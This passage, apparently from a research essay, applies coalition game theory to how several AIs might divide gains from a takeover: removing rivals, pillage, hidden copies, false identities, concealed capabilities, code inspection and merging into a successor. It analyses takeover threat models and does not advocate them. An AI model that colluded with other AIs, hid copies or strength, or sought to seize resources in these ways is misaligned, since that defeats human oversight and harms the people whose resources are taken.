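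A cost of leaving that is high enough to make some division stable may still be too low to stop a cycle that has already begun. In the stronger-pair version, the division 52, 42 and 26 is stable if leaving costs each member of a pair at least 1 unit. But at each step of the cycle, each member of the pair that moves gains 2 units before this cost. If the cost is 1.5 units, every move still benefits the pair that makes it, so the AIs could keep cycling even though a stable division exists.

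Another commenter suggested that adjusting the shares within a coalition could be easier than changing partners. When C offers B 55, A can keep B by matching the offer. This removes the need to switch for small gains, but it doesn't settle the shares, because C can offer 60.

Whether each of these costs would hold back fast AIs depends on what it consists of. Negotiating a new deal might take AIs almost no time. Moving hardware, rebuilding a shared successor system or checking a new partner's code could still be expensive, and faster thinking alone does not get a new power plant built sooner.

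### The difficulty of finding a better coalition

With three agents, it is easy to see who would gain by leaving. But thirty agents can form about a billion coalitions, and a hundred can form more than 10³⁰. A division could last simply because nobody has found the group that would do better by leaving.

Complexity theory gives some support to this idea. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) discusses *graph games*, in which each pair of players has a number for how much they gain or lose by working together, and a coalition's value is the sum over all the pairs inside it. A table of these numbers fully describes the game. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether a graph game has a non-empty core is *co-NP-complete*. A suitable timetable is a short proof that a core is empty, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer the question efficiently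 for every graph game.

The search is hard in the worst cases, but many games have a structure that makes it easy. In a majority vote among 101 agents, for example, nobody needs to compare coalitions, because the 51 agents with the smallest shares can always gain by forming one. If no pair in a graph game loses by working together, the game is convex, so its core is never empty. The hard cases are those in which some pairs do lose by working together, which could well be true of AIs with conflicting goals.

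Speed alone would not help much in those cases. An AI that could check a billion coalitions per second would need about a second to check every coalition of 30 agents, but about 40 trillion years for 100 agents. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more agents in the same time. Better search methods are a greater threat to a division that lasts because checking coalitions is hard, since the AIs need to find just one group whose members would all gain by leaving. They can do that without checking every coalition or finding out whether the core is empty.

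## Dividing gains when agreements cannot be enforced

If nothing enforces the deal between A and B, the stronger one might shut out the other as soon as C is gone. If B expects this, A's offer of 45 units is worth nothing to B, and the pair cannot credibly threaten to leave.

### Removing rivals

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2007), in *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies*, study this problem for juntas and other regimes whose members have no court to enforce their promises. The basic version of their model has five rules:

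- Each player has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members' powers.
- A group can remove everyone else if it has more than half the power of all the players still present.
- Removed players get nothing and never return.
- Nobody can make a binding promise about whom they will remove later.
- When the removals stop, the remaining players share the prize in proportion to their power.

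Each player wants above all to be in the final group. Among the final groups that include it, a player prefers the one with the least total power, because that gives it the largest share.

Two AIs never last as a pair unless they are equally powerful, because the stronger one has more than half the power and removes the other. Three AIs with powers 3, 4 and 5 do last. The 4 and the 5 could remove the 3, which would raise both their shares, but the 5 would then remove the 4. The 4 foresees this and refuses. In each of the other two pairs, the weaker partner refuses for the same reason, so all three AIs stay together.

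A ruling coalition is *self-enforcing* if no subgroup is both able and willing to remove the other members. A subgroup is willing only if it would itself be self-enforcing afterwards, so identifying self-enforcing coalitions requires starting with the smallest groups and working up.

Adding a fourth AI with power 10 brings the total to 22, so a group needs more than 11 to remove the others. No AI has that much alone, and pairs don't last, so only the trios matter. The table lists the trios for this case and for four AIs with powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, where a group needs more than 11.5. Every trio listed has enough power to remove the AI left out.

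| Trio | Strongest member | Other two together | Does the trio last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| 3, 4, 10 | 10 | 7 | No |
| 3, 5, 10 | 10 | 8 | No |
| 4, 5, 10 | 10 | 9 | No |
| 2, 4, 7 | 7 | 6 | No |
| 2, 4, 10 | 10 | 6 | No |
| 2, 7, 10 | 10 | 9 | No |
| 4, 7, 10 | 10 | 11 | Yes |

In the first case, the three weaker AIs remove the strongest. In the second, the three stronger AIs remove the weakest. The AIs with strengths 2, 4 and 7 would also like to remove the AI with strength 10, but the AI with strength 7 would then remove the other two, so the AI with strength 4 is safer with the strongest.

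More power can therefore make an AI worse off. Suppose the fourth AI in the first case, which has a power of 10, could choose its power. Above 12, it would rule alone. Between 5 and 12, the other three would remove it. At 4.5, it could join the AIs with powers of 3 and 4 in removing the one with a power of 5, and it would end up with about 39 percent of the prize. So it would gain by destroying more than half its hardware, as long as the others could see that it could not get the hardware back.

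Some coalition always survives in this model. If the whole group contains a smaller self-enforcing coalition with enough power to remove the rest, such a coalition takes over. Otherwise, the whole group is self-enforcing and survives. Barring exact ties in power, only one outcome is possible.

The core of the same game is empty. In the first case, nobody has a veto, because the 3, the 4 and the 5 can win without the 10, and the 10 can win with any one of them. If promises were binding, the 10 could break up the trio by offering the 3 a bigger share. Without binding promises, that offer is worthless, because the 10 would remove the 3 as soon as the two were alone, and so the bidding that made the outcome unpredictable ends.

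The model also assumes that shares are proportional to power, which removes some of the bargaining. If the members with power 3, 4 and 5 could bargain over their shares, no pair could credibly threaten to drop the third, so almost any split among them might last. We would then know who is in the coalition but very little about what each member gets.

### Nearly equal AIs

When AIs have nearly equal power, with no exact ties, a single AI is stable but a coalition of two is not. A coalition of three is stable because no member can overpower the other two and any pair would be unstable. Coalitions of four, five or six are unstable because some three members hold more than half the power and would form a stable coalition. A coalition of seven is stable because any three members are too weak to take over, and groups of four, five or six would be unstable. The next stable sizes are 15 and 31, each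 twice the previous size plus one.

In Hanson's pie example, if the ten agents are nearly equal and can remove one another for good, six of them would no longer shut out the other four, because three of the six would then remove the other three. Instead, a group of seven would form, and each member would get about a seventh of the pie.

If a group needs more than two thirds of the power to remove the others, the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. A pair of nearly equal AIs is stable because neither can remove the other. Three AIs, which were stable under majority rule, are now unstable because the two strongest have slightly more than two thirds of the power and can trust each other after removing the third.

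Under majority rule, a self-enforcing coalition becomes unstable if it gains or loses a single member, whatever the members' powers. If an AI joins and the old members together outweigh it, they can remove it and stay together as before. If it outweighs all of them combined, it removes them. Losing a member also makes the coalition unstable. If the remaining members formed a self-enforcing coalition, adding the lost member back would make it unstable, but that would recreate the original coalition, which was stable.

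Losing a member is more dangerous to an alliance than adding one, because a loss can set off further removals. Three breakdowns would reduce an alliance of fifteen nearly equal AIs to one. If one of the fifteen broke down, seven of the remaining fourteen would remove the other seven. If one of those seven then broke down, three would remain, and if one of those three broke down, the stronger of the last two would take everything.

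### How patience holds a coalition together

In the basic model, players care only about the final coalition. The same three economists later studied a version with an infinite horizon, in which players also care about what they get along the way. This version supports the economist Gordon Tullock's claim that juntas tend to become dictatorships, but only if the junta's members put little weight on the future.

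For example, suppose the 3, the 4 and the 5 divide a prize every period, and removing a member takes one period. If the 3 helps the 4 remove the 5, the 3 gets 3/7 of one period's prize, about 43 percent, and then the 4 removes it. If the 3 stays loyal, it gets 25 percent every period. With a discount factor below about 0.42, the 3 prefers the larger share once, and the 4 would agree because it ends up with the whole prize. With a higher discount factor, the 3 refuses. The 4 would join the 5 in removing the 3 only if the 4's discount factor is below 0.25.

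If AIs can act against each other within minutes, they would be patient in the relevant sense, because the next period is so close that they lose little by waiting for it. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it next week, or its partners to betray it anyway, would have little to gain from future cooperation.

The later work also compares juntas with democracies, where institutions enforce agreements. If the AIs with powers 2, 4, 7 and 10 could enforce their agreements, the 2 and the 10 could rule together with a combined power of 12, just over the 11.5 they need. Without enforcement, the 10 could then remove the 2, and the ruling coalition is instead the 4, the 7 and the 10, whose combined power is 21. A lack of enforcement can therefore make the ruling coalition larger.

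### When the losers survive

All of this depends on removal being permanent. Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, compares permanent removal with a model in which losers stay and can join later coalitions. In this model, winners also become more powerful, because each member's share of the prize adds to its power. The paper's example has four agents with powers 1, 1.5, 8 and 10, and a prize of 3 each round.

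| | Shares in proportion to power | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Losers removed for good | All four stay together | The three strongest remove the weakest |
| Losers survive | The two weakest keep switching sides | The 8 and the 10 can rule as a pair |

Under equal shares with surviving losers, the agents that start at 8 and 10 grow to 9.5 and 11.5 after one round. The stronger would like to take over alone, but the weaker can call on the two excluded agents. Together the three have 12, just enough to stop it. A pair that would collapse on its own can therefore last when losers outside it would side with the weaker partner.

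When shares are proportional to strength and losers survive, coalitions can instead cycle. Suppose the two weakest agents join the agent with strength 8 and win. That agent takes most of the prize and grows to about 10.3, which makes it stronger than the agent with strength 10. The two weak agents would now get larger shares by joining the 10, so they switch. The 10 then takes most of the next prize and overtakes its rival, and the two weak agents switch back.

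### Pillage games

Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and property*, extends this idea by letting wealth itself be a source of power. In a *pillage game*, any group can take what it likes from a less powerful group, at no cost and with certainty. A move from one division to another succeeds if the players who gain are more powerful, under the current division, than the players who lose. Anyone whose share stays the same remains neutral.

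Pillage games assume that taking from a weaker side uses up no resources, which is reasonable when the weaker side gives way without a fight, as it often does. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, give the examples of merchant ships that surrender to pirates and people who pay taxes to a government they voted against. They also point out that in older models, which use a characteristic function, the thing being divided is useful to its owner but doesn't help its owner win the next contest. Computing capacity would be useful to its owner and would also help it win the next contest.

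*Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) defines each agent's power as its wealth plus its own fixed strength. Suppose A, B and C are dividing 120 units of capacity and have strengths of 200, 190 and 180 in the same units. If C holds 60 of the 120 units, its power is 240.

For a division to be in the core, any AI that holds units must be at least as powerful as the other two together, since otherwise those two could take its units and both gain. Two AIs can't both meet this condition unless the third has no power. So when all three have some power, a core division must give everything to one AI. A has the best chance of defending all 120 units, but its power would then be 320 and B and C together would have 370, so the core is empty.

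In general, if v is an agent's strength, a is the strongest agent and the total wealth is 1, the core is empty exactly when

v_b + v_c − v_a > 1.

Even when the core is empty, a stable set in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense may exist. If the strongest agent's strength exceeds the weakest's by no more than half the total wealth, the only stable set consists of the three equal two-way splits. Here the strengths of A and C differ by 20, well below 60, so the stable divisions are 60-60-0, 60-0-60 and 0-60-60.

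The majority game also has unequal stable sets, such as the convention that fixes C's share at 10 units. That convention fails under pillage, because A can take units from B whenever A is more powerful.

The 60-60-0 split avoids the same weakness if A looks ahead. A has a power of 260 and B has 250, so A can take B's 60 units while C, which has nothing either way, stays neutral. But B and C can then overpower A and split the 120 between themselves, leaving A with nothing. If A expects this, it doesn't attack B. Jordan proved that stable sets in pillage games can always be interpreted as the result of farsighted agents sharing such expectations.

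In the junta model, A would remove B, because C would already be gone. Here C's survival protects B, even though C gets nothing for it.

A's extra strength doesn't earn it a larger share. If the strengths were 220, 210 and 150, A's lead over C would be 70, enough to take C's 60 in a 0-60-60 split while B stayed neutral. The equal splits would then no longer form a stable set, and Kerber and colleagues prove that no other stable set exists. Unequal strength therefore doesn't change the predicted shares until it rules out a stable set, and then the theory makes no prediction.

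The results are different if most of an AI's power comes from what it holds. Suppose each AI has a strength of only 50. An AI that gets all 120 units has a power of 170, while the other two have 100 between them, so it keeps everything. If the AIs have no strength of their own, the stable set contains nine divisions: one AI has everything, two have half each, or one has half and the others have a quarter each. In the last kind, the two smaller AIs together exactly balance the largest. But for many combinations of strengths with a non-empty core, there is no stable set, which Kerber and colleagues consider an obstacle to testing the theory.

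### Gains that depend on what outsiders do

The original table gives A and B 90 units whatever C does. When a coalition's value depends on how the other players group themselves, we need a *partition function*, which gives each coalition a value for each possible grouping of the others. Whether the core is empty can then depend on what a departing coalition expects the others to do.

*Cores of games with positive externalities* (Chander, 2010) discusses an example by the economist Eric Maskin. Three agents can produce 24 together, and the three possible pairs can produce 12, 13 and 14. An agent on its own gets 0 if the other two stay apart and 9 if they form a pair, because it then benefits from their work without contributing.

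If an agent that leaves expects the other two to separate, it expects to get nothing. A split of 8 each is then in the core, because no pair can get more than 14. If each agent expects the other two to stay together when it leaves, it needs at least 9 to remain. The three agents would then need 27 in total, which is more than the 24 available, so the core is empty.

*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) allows for expectations between these extremes. If each agent assigns probability p to the other two pairing up, leaving is worth 9p. An equal split is stable as long as 9p is at most 8, so the core is empty only if p is above 8/9, when each agent is very confident of a free ride.

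Two assumptions about outsiders are especially common. One, used in the *α-core*, is that they do whatever harms the departing coalition most. The other, used in the *γ-core*, is that they split up and each act in their own interest. A coalition can expect at least as much under the second assumption as under the first, so the γ-core is never larger than the α-core and may be empty when the α-core isn't.

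In the stronger-pair version of the three-AI game, each AI left out of a pair might be able to sabotage that pair. If sabotage would reduce any pair's total by at least 2 units, the α-core contains the division 52, 42 and 26, because each pair could gain only 2 units by leaving. But if sabotage would leave C worse off, C won't do it once A and B have left. The γ-core accounts for this and is empty.

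Chander argues that the α-core is often too large because it assumes that outsiders will do as much harm as they can to any coalition that leaves. If two competing firms can each drive the other's profit to zero, any division of their joint profit is in the α-core. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023), which studies systems of interacting agents, likewise finds that the core is never empty under its pessimistic definition. It adds that researchers on such systems have rarely studied stability when coalitions affect one another.

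The γ-core's assumption that the remaining agents separate when one leaves needs defending too, since in Maskin's example the other two could still make 14 as a pair. Chander argues that they may do better by refusing to cooperate until the third agent returns. The agent that left gets nothing while they stay separate, so it has a reason to come back. An equal split among all three would then give them 8 each, compared with 7 each if they shared 14 equally as a pair. This works only if they lose little by waiting. Maskin had reached a different conclusion by assuming that agents could commit to staying out of a coalition. The first agent then stays out and collects 9 while the other two produce at most 14, so at least one of the possible 24 units is lost.

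For AIs competing over the same resources, the assumption that outsiders will split up may be too optimistic. In Maskin's example, a player on its own benefits when the others cooperate, but an AI trying to seize territory would probably prefer its rivals divided. Suppose four AIs could get 120 together. A pair could get 70 if the other two stayed apart but only 40 if those two joined forces, and no other subgroup could get more than 30 per member. An equal split gives each pair 60. If every pair expects its rivals to split up, every pair wants to leave the equal split and the core is empty, whereas the equal split is stable if every pair expects its rivals to unite.

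### How well the assumptions fit AI systems

It is doubtful that software can be permanently removed. To remove an AI for good, the others would have to find and delete every copy, including any it had hidden in advance. Taking away its hardware might be enough for a while, but a surviving copy could offer its help to a weaker member of the ruling coalition. The pillage model, in which losers remain potential allies, therefore seems more realistic than the junta model. Still, a stored copy with no hardware to run on has very little strength, and C couldn't protect B if it couldn't act.

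The assumption that power is fixed is even more doubtful. An AI with access to spare hardware could double its power by copying itself, and a software upgrade could have a similar effect. In the junta model, three nearly equal AIs can tolerate a lot of growth, because one must become about twice as powerful as each of the others before it can remove both. Larger coalitions can tolerate less. Seven nearly equal AIs become unstable if three of them grow by more than a third while the rest do not grow, and fifteen become unstable if seven grow by more than a seventh.

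Expected growth in one system's power can cause conflict before the growth happens. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a fight over 120 units, and a fight would destroy 20 of them. Each can expect 50 from fighting now. If A is about to upgrade itself and will have an 80 percent chance of winning next week, B could then expect only 20 from a fight. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 60 each to fighting now, but A can't bind itself to respect that split once it is stronger, so B has a reason to attack today. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo, 2023) studies a similar problem in human politics, where a ruler occasionally gets chances to grab more power and an opposition occasionally gets chances to fight.

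A could try to reassure B by giving up the upgrade or by letting B upgrade too, but either might have drawbacks. Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* gives the example of land reform, which may raise total output but also deprive the original owners of the power to insist on compensation, so they block it. For the same reason, AIs might leave chips with an owner that uses them badly.

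Both models also assume that everyone knows how powerful everyone else is. The coalition of 4, 7 and 10 lasts because the strongest member's power, 10, is less than the other two's combined power, 11. If the strongest AI has secretly reached 11.5, it can remove the other two, and they would have been wrong to join it. An AI's power is hard to measure if it depends on undisclosed capabilities or hidden copies, and in the junta model an AI has a reason to look weaker than it is. Fights between AIs could also use up resources, and the stronger side might not win. If pillage destroys much of what the winner takes, more divisions can last, because fewer attacks are worth making.

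The models would matter much less if AIs could make binding agreements by inspecting each other's code. Without such agreements, a coalition's stability depends on each member's belief that it could be removed next. Some writers extend this "we could be next" reasoning to whether AIs would respect human property, but in the junta model it protects only players whose removal would leave the others unable to trust one another. It does not protect the AI with power 2 when the other three can remove that AI and remain a stable coalition.

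## Copies, correlated reasoning and merged AIs

AIs differ from the members of juntas and legislatures in ways that could affect how a group divides its gains. Many copies of one AI can run at once and reason identically. AIs might also be able to read each other's code or merge into a single successor.

### When all ten agents follow one policy

Suppose that all ten agents in Hanson's pie reason in the same way and know it. They start with an equal split, and each considers the policy of seeking a place in a group of six that takes everything. An agent that ignores the link between its reasoning and the others' compares a sixth with its present tenth and goes ahead. But if its choice settles what all ten do, four agents must end up outside, and it could be one of them. It has a 6/10 chance of getting 1/6, so its expected share is

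6/10 × 1/6 = 1/10,

which is what it already has. The agents gain nothing on average from the policy, and they lose by it if regrouping costs anything or if they dislike risk.

The argument works only if the agents are in identical positions. In the three-AI game, suppose each AI has 40 and considers the policy "leave if you belong to the most valuable pair." All three can adopt it, but A and B know that they are that pair and will get 45 each, while C knows that it will get nothing. C's reasoning the same way gives A and B no reason to stay.

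The correlation also has to include everyone. If only six of the ten reason alike, and they know who they are, each can expect the other five to leave when it does, and they then get a sixth each. In this case correlation helps the six break away, because they can coordinate without communicating.

Even if both conditions hold, something has to select the six, since identical agents would otherwise all do the same thing. Suppose they draw lots. The six winners then know that they can each have a sixth for certain, and to turn it down they would have to decide as if they had not seen the result. *Timeless Decision Theory* contains a purer case of this problem. A being that predicts people reliably flips a coin. On tails it pays you $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over $1,000 on heads. The coin lands heads, and it asks for the $1,000. Yudkowsky thought you should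 pay, because an agent expecting such offers would want to be the kind that pays, but he had no general theory that gave this answer. The case for restraint is weaker with the pie. Before the draw, taking part and keeping the equal split were both worth a tenth on average, so even an agent that would pay the $1,000 has no clear reason to give up its place.

Yudkowsky had no general theory for dividing the pie either. His decision theory worked when the other agents' decisions depended only on his own choice, because the problem specified this or because everyone's situation was symmetrical. It did not cover cases where many agents have different options and each bases its decision on how the others' decisions depend on its own. The commenter who identified the pie problem as having an empty core added that nobody seemed to have a really good solution.

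Other readers tried to find one, and one of them suggested voting at random. With two slices of cake and three voters, each voter votes to give one slice to itself and the other to a randomly chosen partner, and they repeat the vote until two ballots match. Each voter can expect two thirds of a slice on average, but the voter who ends up with none would want to vote again.

Another reader proposed recruiting five partners who promise not to defect. If any did, the loyal members would shut them out of future dealings and offer their places to outsiders for slightly more than a sixth each. Suppose two defect. The loyal four can win over two outsiders, since the defectors had offered them only an eighth each. But the defectors can then offer those two a fifth each and the other two outsiders a tenth each, and keep a fifth each for themselves. All six gain, and they don't need votes from the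 loyal four, who have promised to shun the defectors.

### Correlated agents with different goals

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* applies correlated reasoning to agents whose goals differ. The universe may be large enough to contain many agents who reason much as we do but are too far away to ever interact with us. If we give some weight to their goals, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours, and everyone could benefit. Nobody can negotiate or enforce a deal, so cooperation depends entirely on the correlation between their reasoning and ours.

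Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem and suggests that distant agents might settle on the Nash bargaining solution. This solution is simple and follows from plausible axioms, so similar agents looking for a rule might all choose it. He describes this as a judgment about psychological plausibility and has no game-theoretic proof of it.

The Nash solution can also give a subgroup a reason to break away. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents get a payoff of 3 each if they pursue only their own goals. The first two can help each other efficiently and reach 5 each, while the third can do little for either of them. The Nash solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third 5.67. The first two would do better by cooperating only with each other, which would give the three agents 5, 5 and 3. That outcome is in the core.

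Treutlein proves that a stable compromise always exists under two assumptions. The first is that each agent's contribution to the others' goals has the same value whatever the other agents do. The second is that agents left out of a group may form efficient compromises of their own, even ones that happen to be bad for the group, but don't act just to harm it.

The second assumption matters because a group's cooperation can hurt outsiders. In another of his examples, three agents who each pursue their own goals get 5, 5 and 15. The first two can instead cooperate and get 8 each, but the third then gets only 5, because it benefited from what they were doing before. If the third agent insists on the 15 it gets when nobody cooperates, no compromise can satisfy both it and the pair, and the core is empty. If it accepts that the other two will cooperate without it, it can insist on no more than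 5, and the division 8, 8 and 5 is stable.

The theorem doesn't apply to Hanson's pie, which violates the first assumption. One agent's vote wins nothing alone, but it wins the whole pie if five others have already voted the same way. AIs competing for the same chips or territory are in a similar position, whereas agents in distant parts of the universe can't take anything from one another.

Treutlein leaves open how to choose among stable compromises. He points to ideas that might help, including Vanessa Kosoy's 2015 work on superrationality in arbitrary games and Diffractor's 2022 "ROSE value," a proposal for bargaining that resists threats. His model doesn't include either.

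An AI that cooperates for these reasons need not be generous. Yudkowsky's advice for a prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate only if the other agent's cooperation depends on one's own, and to defect if the other agent will cooperate regardless. A and B could therefore accept this kind of decision theory, recognize that C accepts it too, and still leave C with nothing. They would share with C only if that got them more of what they wanted.

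Agents that accept the same theory won't necessarily make correlated choices. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that two agents with the same ideal may model a situation differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. It also argues that competition probably wouldn't make all AIs bargain alike, since the best way to bargain depends on who an AI expects to bargain with.

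### Blocs of copies

Correlation is likely to be strongest among copies of the same model. Copies that share a goal and can count on each other act as one player. Suppose the ten agents in Hanson's pie are copies of a few models, and six votes are still enough to take everything.

| Sizes of the blocs | Who can win | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate agents | Any six | Empty |
| 4, 3, 3 | Any two blocs | Empty |
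| 4, 2, 2, 2 | The four with any other bloc, or the three twos together | Empty |
| 5, 3, 2 | The five with either other bloc | Everything goes to the five |
| 5, 5 | Only both together | Any split |
| 6, 4 | The six alone | Everything goes to the six |

With blocs of 4, 3 and 3, the game is the three-player majority game again, and the extra copy in the largest bloc makes no difference. If one agent moves from a bloc of three to the bloc of four, the sizes become 5, 3 and 2. The largest bloc now has a veto, because the other two have only five votes between them, and the core gives it everything. So correlation can remove the instability, but only by giving one bloc a veto, which makes the division very unequal.

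When a takeover needs nearly all the AIs, a small bloc can veto it. If k of n AIs are needed, a bloc has a veto when fewer than k AIs remain outside it. For example, if 99 of 100 are needed, two copies that always act together have a veto, so the core is no longer empty.

Being in a larger bloc doesn't always give each copy a larger share. With blocs of 4, 3 and 3, the Shapley value gives each bloc a third of the gains, which is about 0.08 per copy in the bloc of four and 0.11 per copy in the blocs of three. With blocs of 5, 3 and 2, the bloc of five gets two thirds, or about 0.13 per copy.

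All this assumes that the copies want the same outcome. Copies of an AI that wants more paperclips in the world share a goal, but copies of an AI that wants computing capacity for itself are rivals. Rival copies might still choose alike and share equally while their positions are identical. If only one gains access to a data center, their positions are no longer symmetric, and each knows well how the other will want to use an advantage.

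Bargaining rules also differ in how they count copies. Treutlein gives an example in which two players share a goal, a third has a different one, and they have one unit of gains to divide. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives all players the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain, gives half the unit to the shared goal. The Nash solution gives it two thirds, which Treutlein prefers because two of the three players hold that goal. But AIs can be copied, and under the Nash solution nine copies bargaining against one other AI would win nine tenths of the gains for their goal. An AI that expected the others to use this solution would therefore have a reason to copy itself before bargaining.

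### Posing as more players, or fewer

An AI might be able to increase its share without making real copies of itself. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, by Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, studies agents on the internet that can use several names. In its example, a project needs three skills. One agent has the first skill and another has the other two. Both agents are essential, so the Shapley value gives them half each. If the second agent poses as two agents with one skill each, the project seems to have three essential members. Each name gets a third, so the second agent collects two thirds. The nucleolus changes in the same way.

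The example also proves that no rule can divide the whole gain, treat interchangeable players equally, and never reward players for using false names. Equal treatment gives two essential players half each and three a third each, so a player who poses as two raises its share from half to two thirds.

Splitting can also reduce a player's total Shapley share. In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) examine three players with two votes each. When one of them splits into two players with one vote each, the pair's combined share depends on how many of the six votes are needed to win.

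| Votes needed | Share before splitting | Share after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Splitting in two benefits the player when all six votes are needed, because both halves are essential, but hurts the player when five are needed, because the others can win with just one half.

Splitting one AI into several can also affect whether a stable division exists. Suppose three AIs have 2, 1 and 1 units of power, and a takeover needs 3. The strongest AI has a veto, so the core gives it everything, and its Shapley share is 2/3. If it splits into two AIs with one unit each, any three of the four AIs can take over. No AI then has a veto, so the core is empty, and the two halves' combined Shapley share falls to 1/2.

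This assumes that the halves act separately. If one AI secretly controls both, the others still can't win without it. It could reveal this and refuse to take part unless it got a larger share, although the others might not believe it. So even though a formula divides the gains according to the declared players, whether that division is stable depends on what each AI can actually withhold.

Aziz and colleagues prove that a player who splits in two always ends up with less than double its original Shapley share. Splitting can also shrink the share, by a factor of up to (n + 1)/2 in a game with n players, which is 5.5 for ten players. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that when several large players split at once, their combined share can't exceed twice their proportion of the total weight. Finding out whether any split would help is computationally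 hard in general but easy when the weights are small whole numbers.

One remedy is to divide the gains among skills instead of among identities. Yokoo and colleagues show that an agent then gains nothing by splitting into several identities, and several agents gain nothing by posing as one, but an agent can gain by hiding a skill. Suppose a project needs skill a and either b or c, and one agent has both b and c. The core for skills pays that agent nothing, because either of its skills can replace the other. If it hides c, b becomes essential, and an equal split between a and b gives the agent half.

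Yokoo and colleagues therefore define an *anonymity-proof core*, in which the payments for skills are always in the core and no agent gains by hiding a skill. This core can be empty even when every set of skills has a non-empty core. A weaker version always exists, but groups may still have a reason to leave under it. *Anonymity-proof Shapley value* is an attempt to adapt the Shapley value to the same problem. These rules depend on an organizer who knows every possible skill and what each combination would produce. AIs dividing the proceeds of a takeover would have no such organizer, and some could have capabilities that the others had never seen.

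### Reading each other's code

If AIs could read each other's code, they wouldn't have to guess how the others would choose. The simplest program that uses this ability cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. More flexible versions cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that this doesn't require any special decision theory, because each program's code directly affects what the program reading it does.

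Such programs work well when everyone agrees on the outcome and only fears betrayal. The essay distinguishes this from bargaining, in which the agents want different outcomes, and argues that greater capability doesn't guarantee a solution to bargaining. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post who had worked on such programs reached a similar view. Cases in which agents have different positions seemed hard to the commenter because fair division is hard, but the commenter thought the same programming trick would work once everyone accepted a procedure for dividing gains.

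In the three-AI game, each AI could run a program that joins the alliance only if the other two programs accept a division of 50, 40 and 30. The same method would enforce 40 each, 100 for A and 10 each for the others, or a deal between A and B that excludes C. In the stronger-pair version, where every division leaves some pair able to do better on its own, code inspection therefore makes both promises to stay and threats to leave more credible.

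Being able to verify promises could even destabilize a coalition that would otherwise last. In the junta model, the trio of 3, 4 and 5 is safe from the 10 only because the 10's promises aren't binding. If the 3 could verify a promise in the 10's code, it could safely switch sides, and the 4 and the 5 would have to make it a better offer to keep it.

An AI could commit to making only fair demands and to punishing unfair ones. This works if the others do the same, or if they read the commitment and adapt to it. But an AI may prefer not to read it. If A commits to demanding 60 before looking at B's program, B can no longer lower A's demand by committing first. B has the same reason to commit without looking at A's program, so their demands may add up to more than the total gain. The essay argues that agents who ignore any information that would weaken their bargaining position still have this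 problem, because each can gain by demanding more if it expects the other to give way.

Yudkowsky later proposed a way for two agents with different ideas of fairness to avoid the worst conflicts. Each starts with the outcome it considers fair, such as 100 for each. If the other agent refuses, the first will accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and so on. Because each concession makes both worse off, neither gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness. They waste part of the gains, but less than they would by fighting. One objection in the essay is that an AI might refuse to take part. If it expects the other to back down from a fight, it has no reason to agree to a procedure that makes it safer for the other to demand more.

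A further difficulty with three AIs is that B can offer A or C a separate deal while those two are making concessions to each other.

### Merging into one successor

AIs could hand their resources to a successor that pursues a weighted sum of their goals, instead of keeping a deal with each other. If the successor works as intended and the AIs hand over all their resources, there are no separate partners left to break the agreement.

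A merger also avoids the waste that arises when agents weight the same goals differently, because a single successor uses one set of weights throughout. Treutlein shows that agents who each maximize a weighted sum generally need to use the same weights to reach an efficient outcome. If one agent gives up two units of A's goal for each unit of B's, while another trades them one for one, they could shift their efforts in opposite directions and achieve more of both goals.

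The AIs still need a way to choose the weights, and the effect of the weights depends on how each AI values additional resources. Suppose the three AIs in the original game choose weights of 5, 4 and 3, in proportion to the only stable division (50, 40 and 30). The successor then divides the 120 units to maximize the weighted sum.

| Value of x units to each AI | A, B and C receive | Pair that could do better alone |
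|---|---|---|
| x | 120, 0, 0 | B and C |
| √x | 60, 38.4, 21.6 | B and C |
| log x | 50, 40, 30 | None |

In the first case, each unit adds most to the sum if A has it, so A gets everything. If the weights were equal, the successor would have no reason to prefer one division over another. In the logarithmic case, the shares are proportional to the weights. The AIs could get the Shapley division of 45, 40 and 35 by choosing weights of 9, 8 and 7, but they would first have to agree on that division.

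Another problem is that the sum depends on the units of each AI's utility function. Doubling all the numbers in a utility function doesn't change what the AI prefers, but it affects the sum in the same way as doubling the AI's weight. Oesterheld suggested rescaling the utility functions so that they all vary equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects with an example in which they already do. One agent can sacrifice 1 unit so that the other gains 3, and the other has no useful favor to offer in return. Maximizing the sum requires this sacrifice, so the first agent would do better to refuse the compromise. Treutlein recommends choosing the outcome first and working out the weights afterwards.

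In the stronger-pair version, the core is empty, so whatever weights are chosen, at least one pair has a reason to leave. A full merger could still hold if it became irreversible before any pair broke away.

A partial merger could make the rest of the bargaining stable. If A and B merge first, their successor can get 96 alone and 120 with C. Only two players remain, so any division of the 120 that gives C between 0 and 24 is in the core. If the successor and C split the gain from cooperating equally, C gets 12 and the successor gets 108. Under the same rule, A gets 25 if B and C merge first, and B gets 20 if A and C merge first. The merged pair always gets at least 95, which is more than it could get alone, so every AI has an incentive to be part of the first merger.

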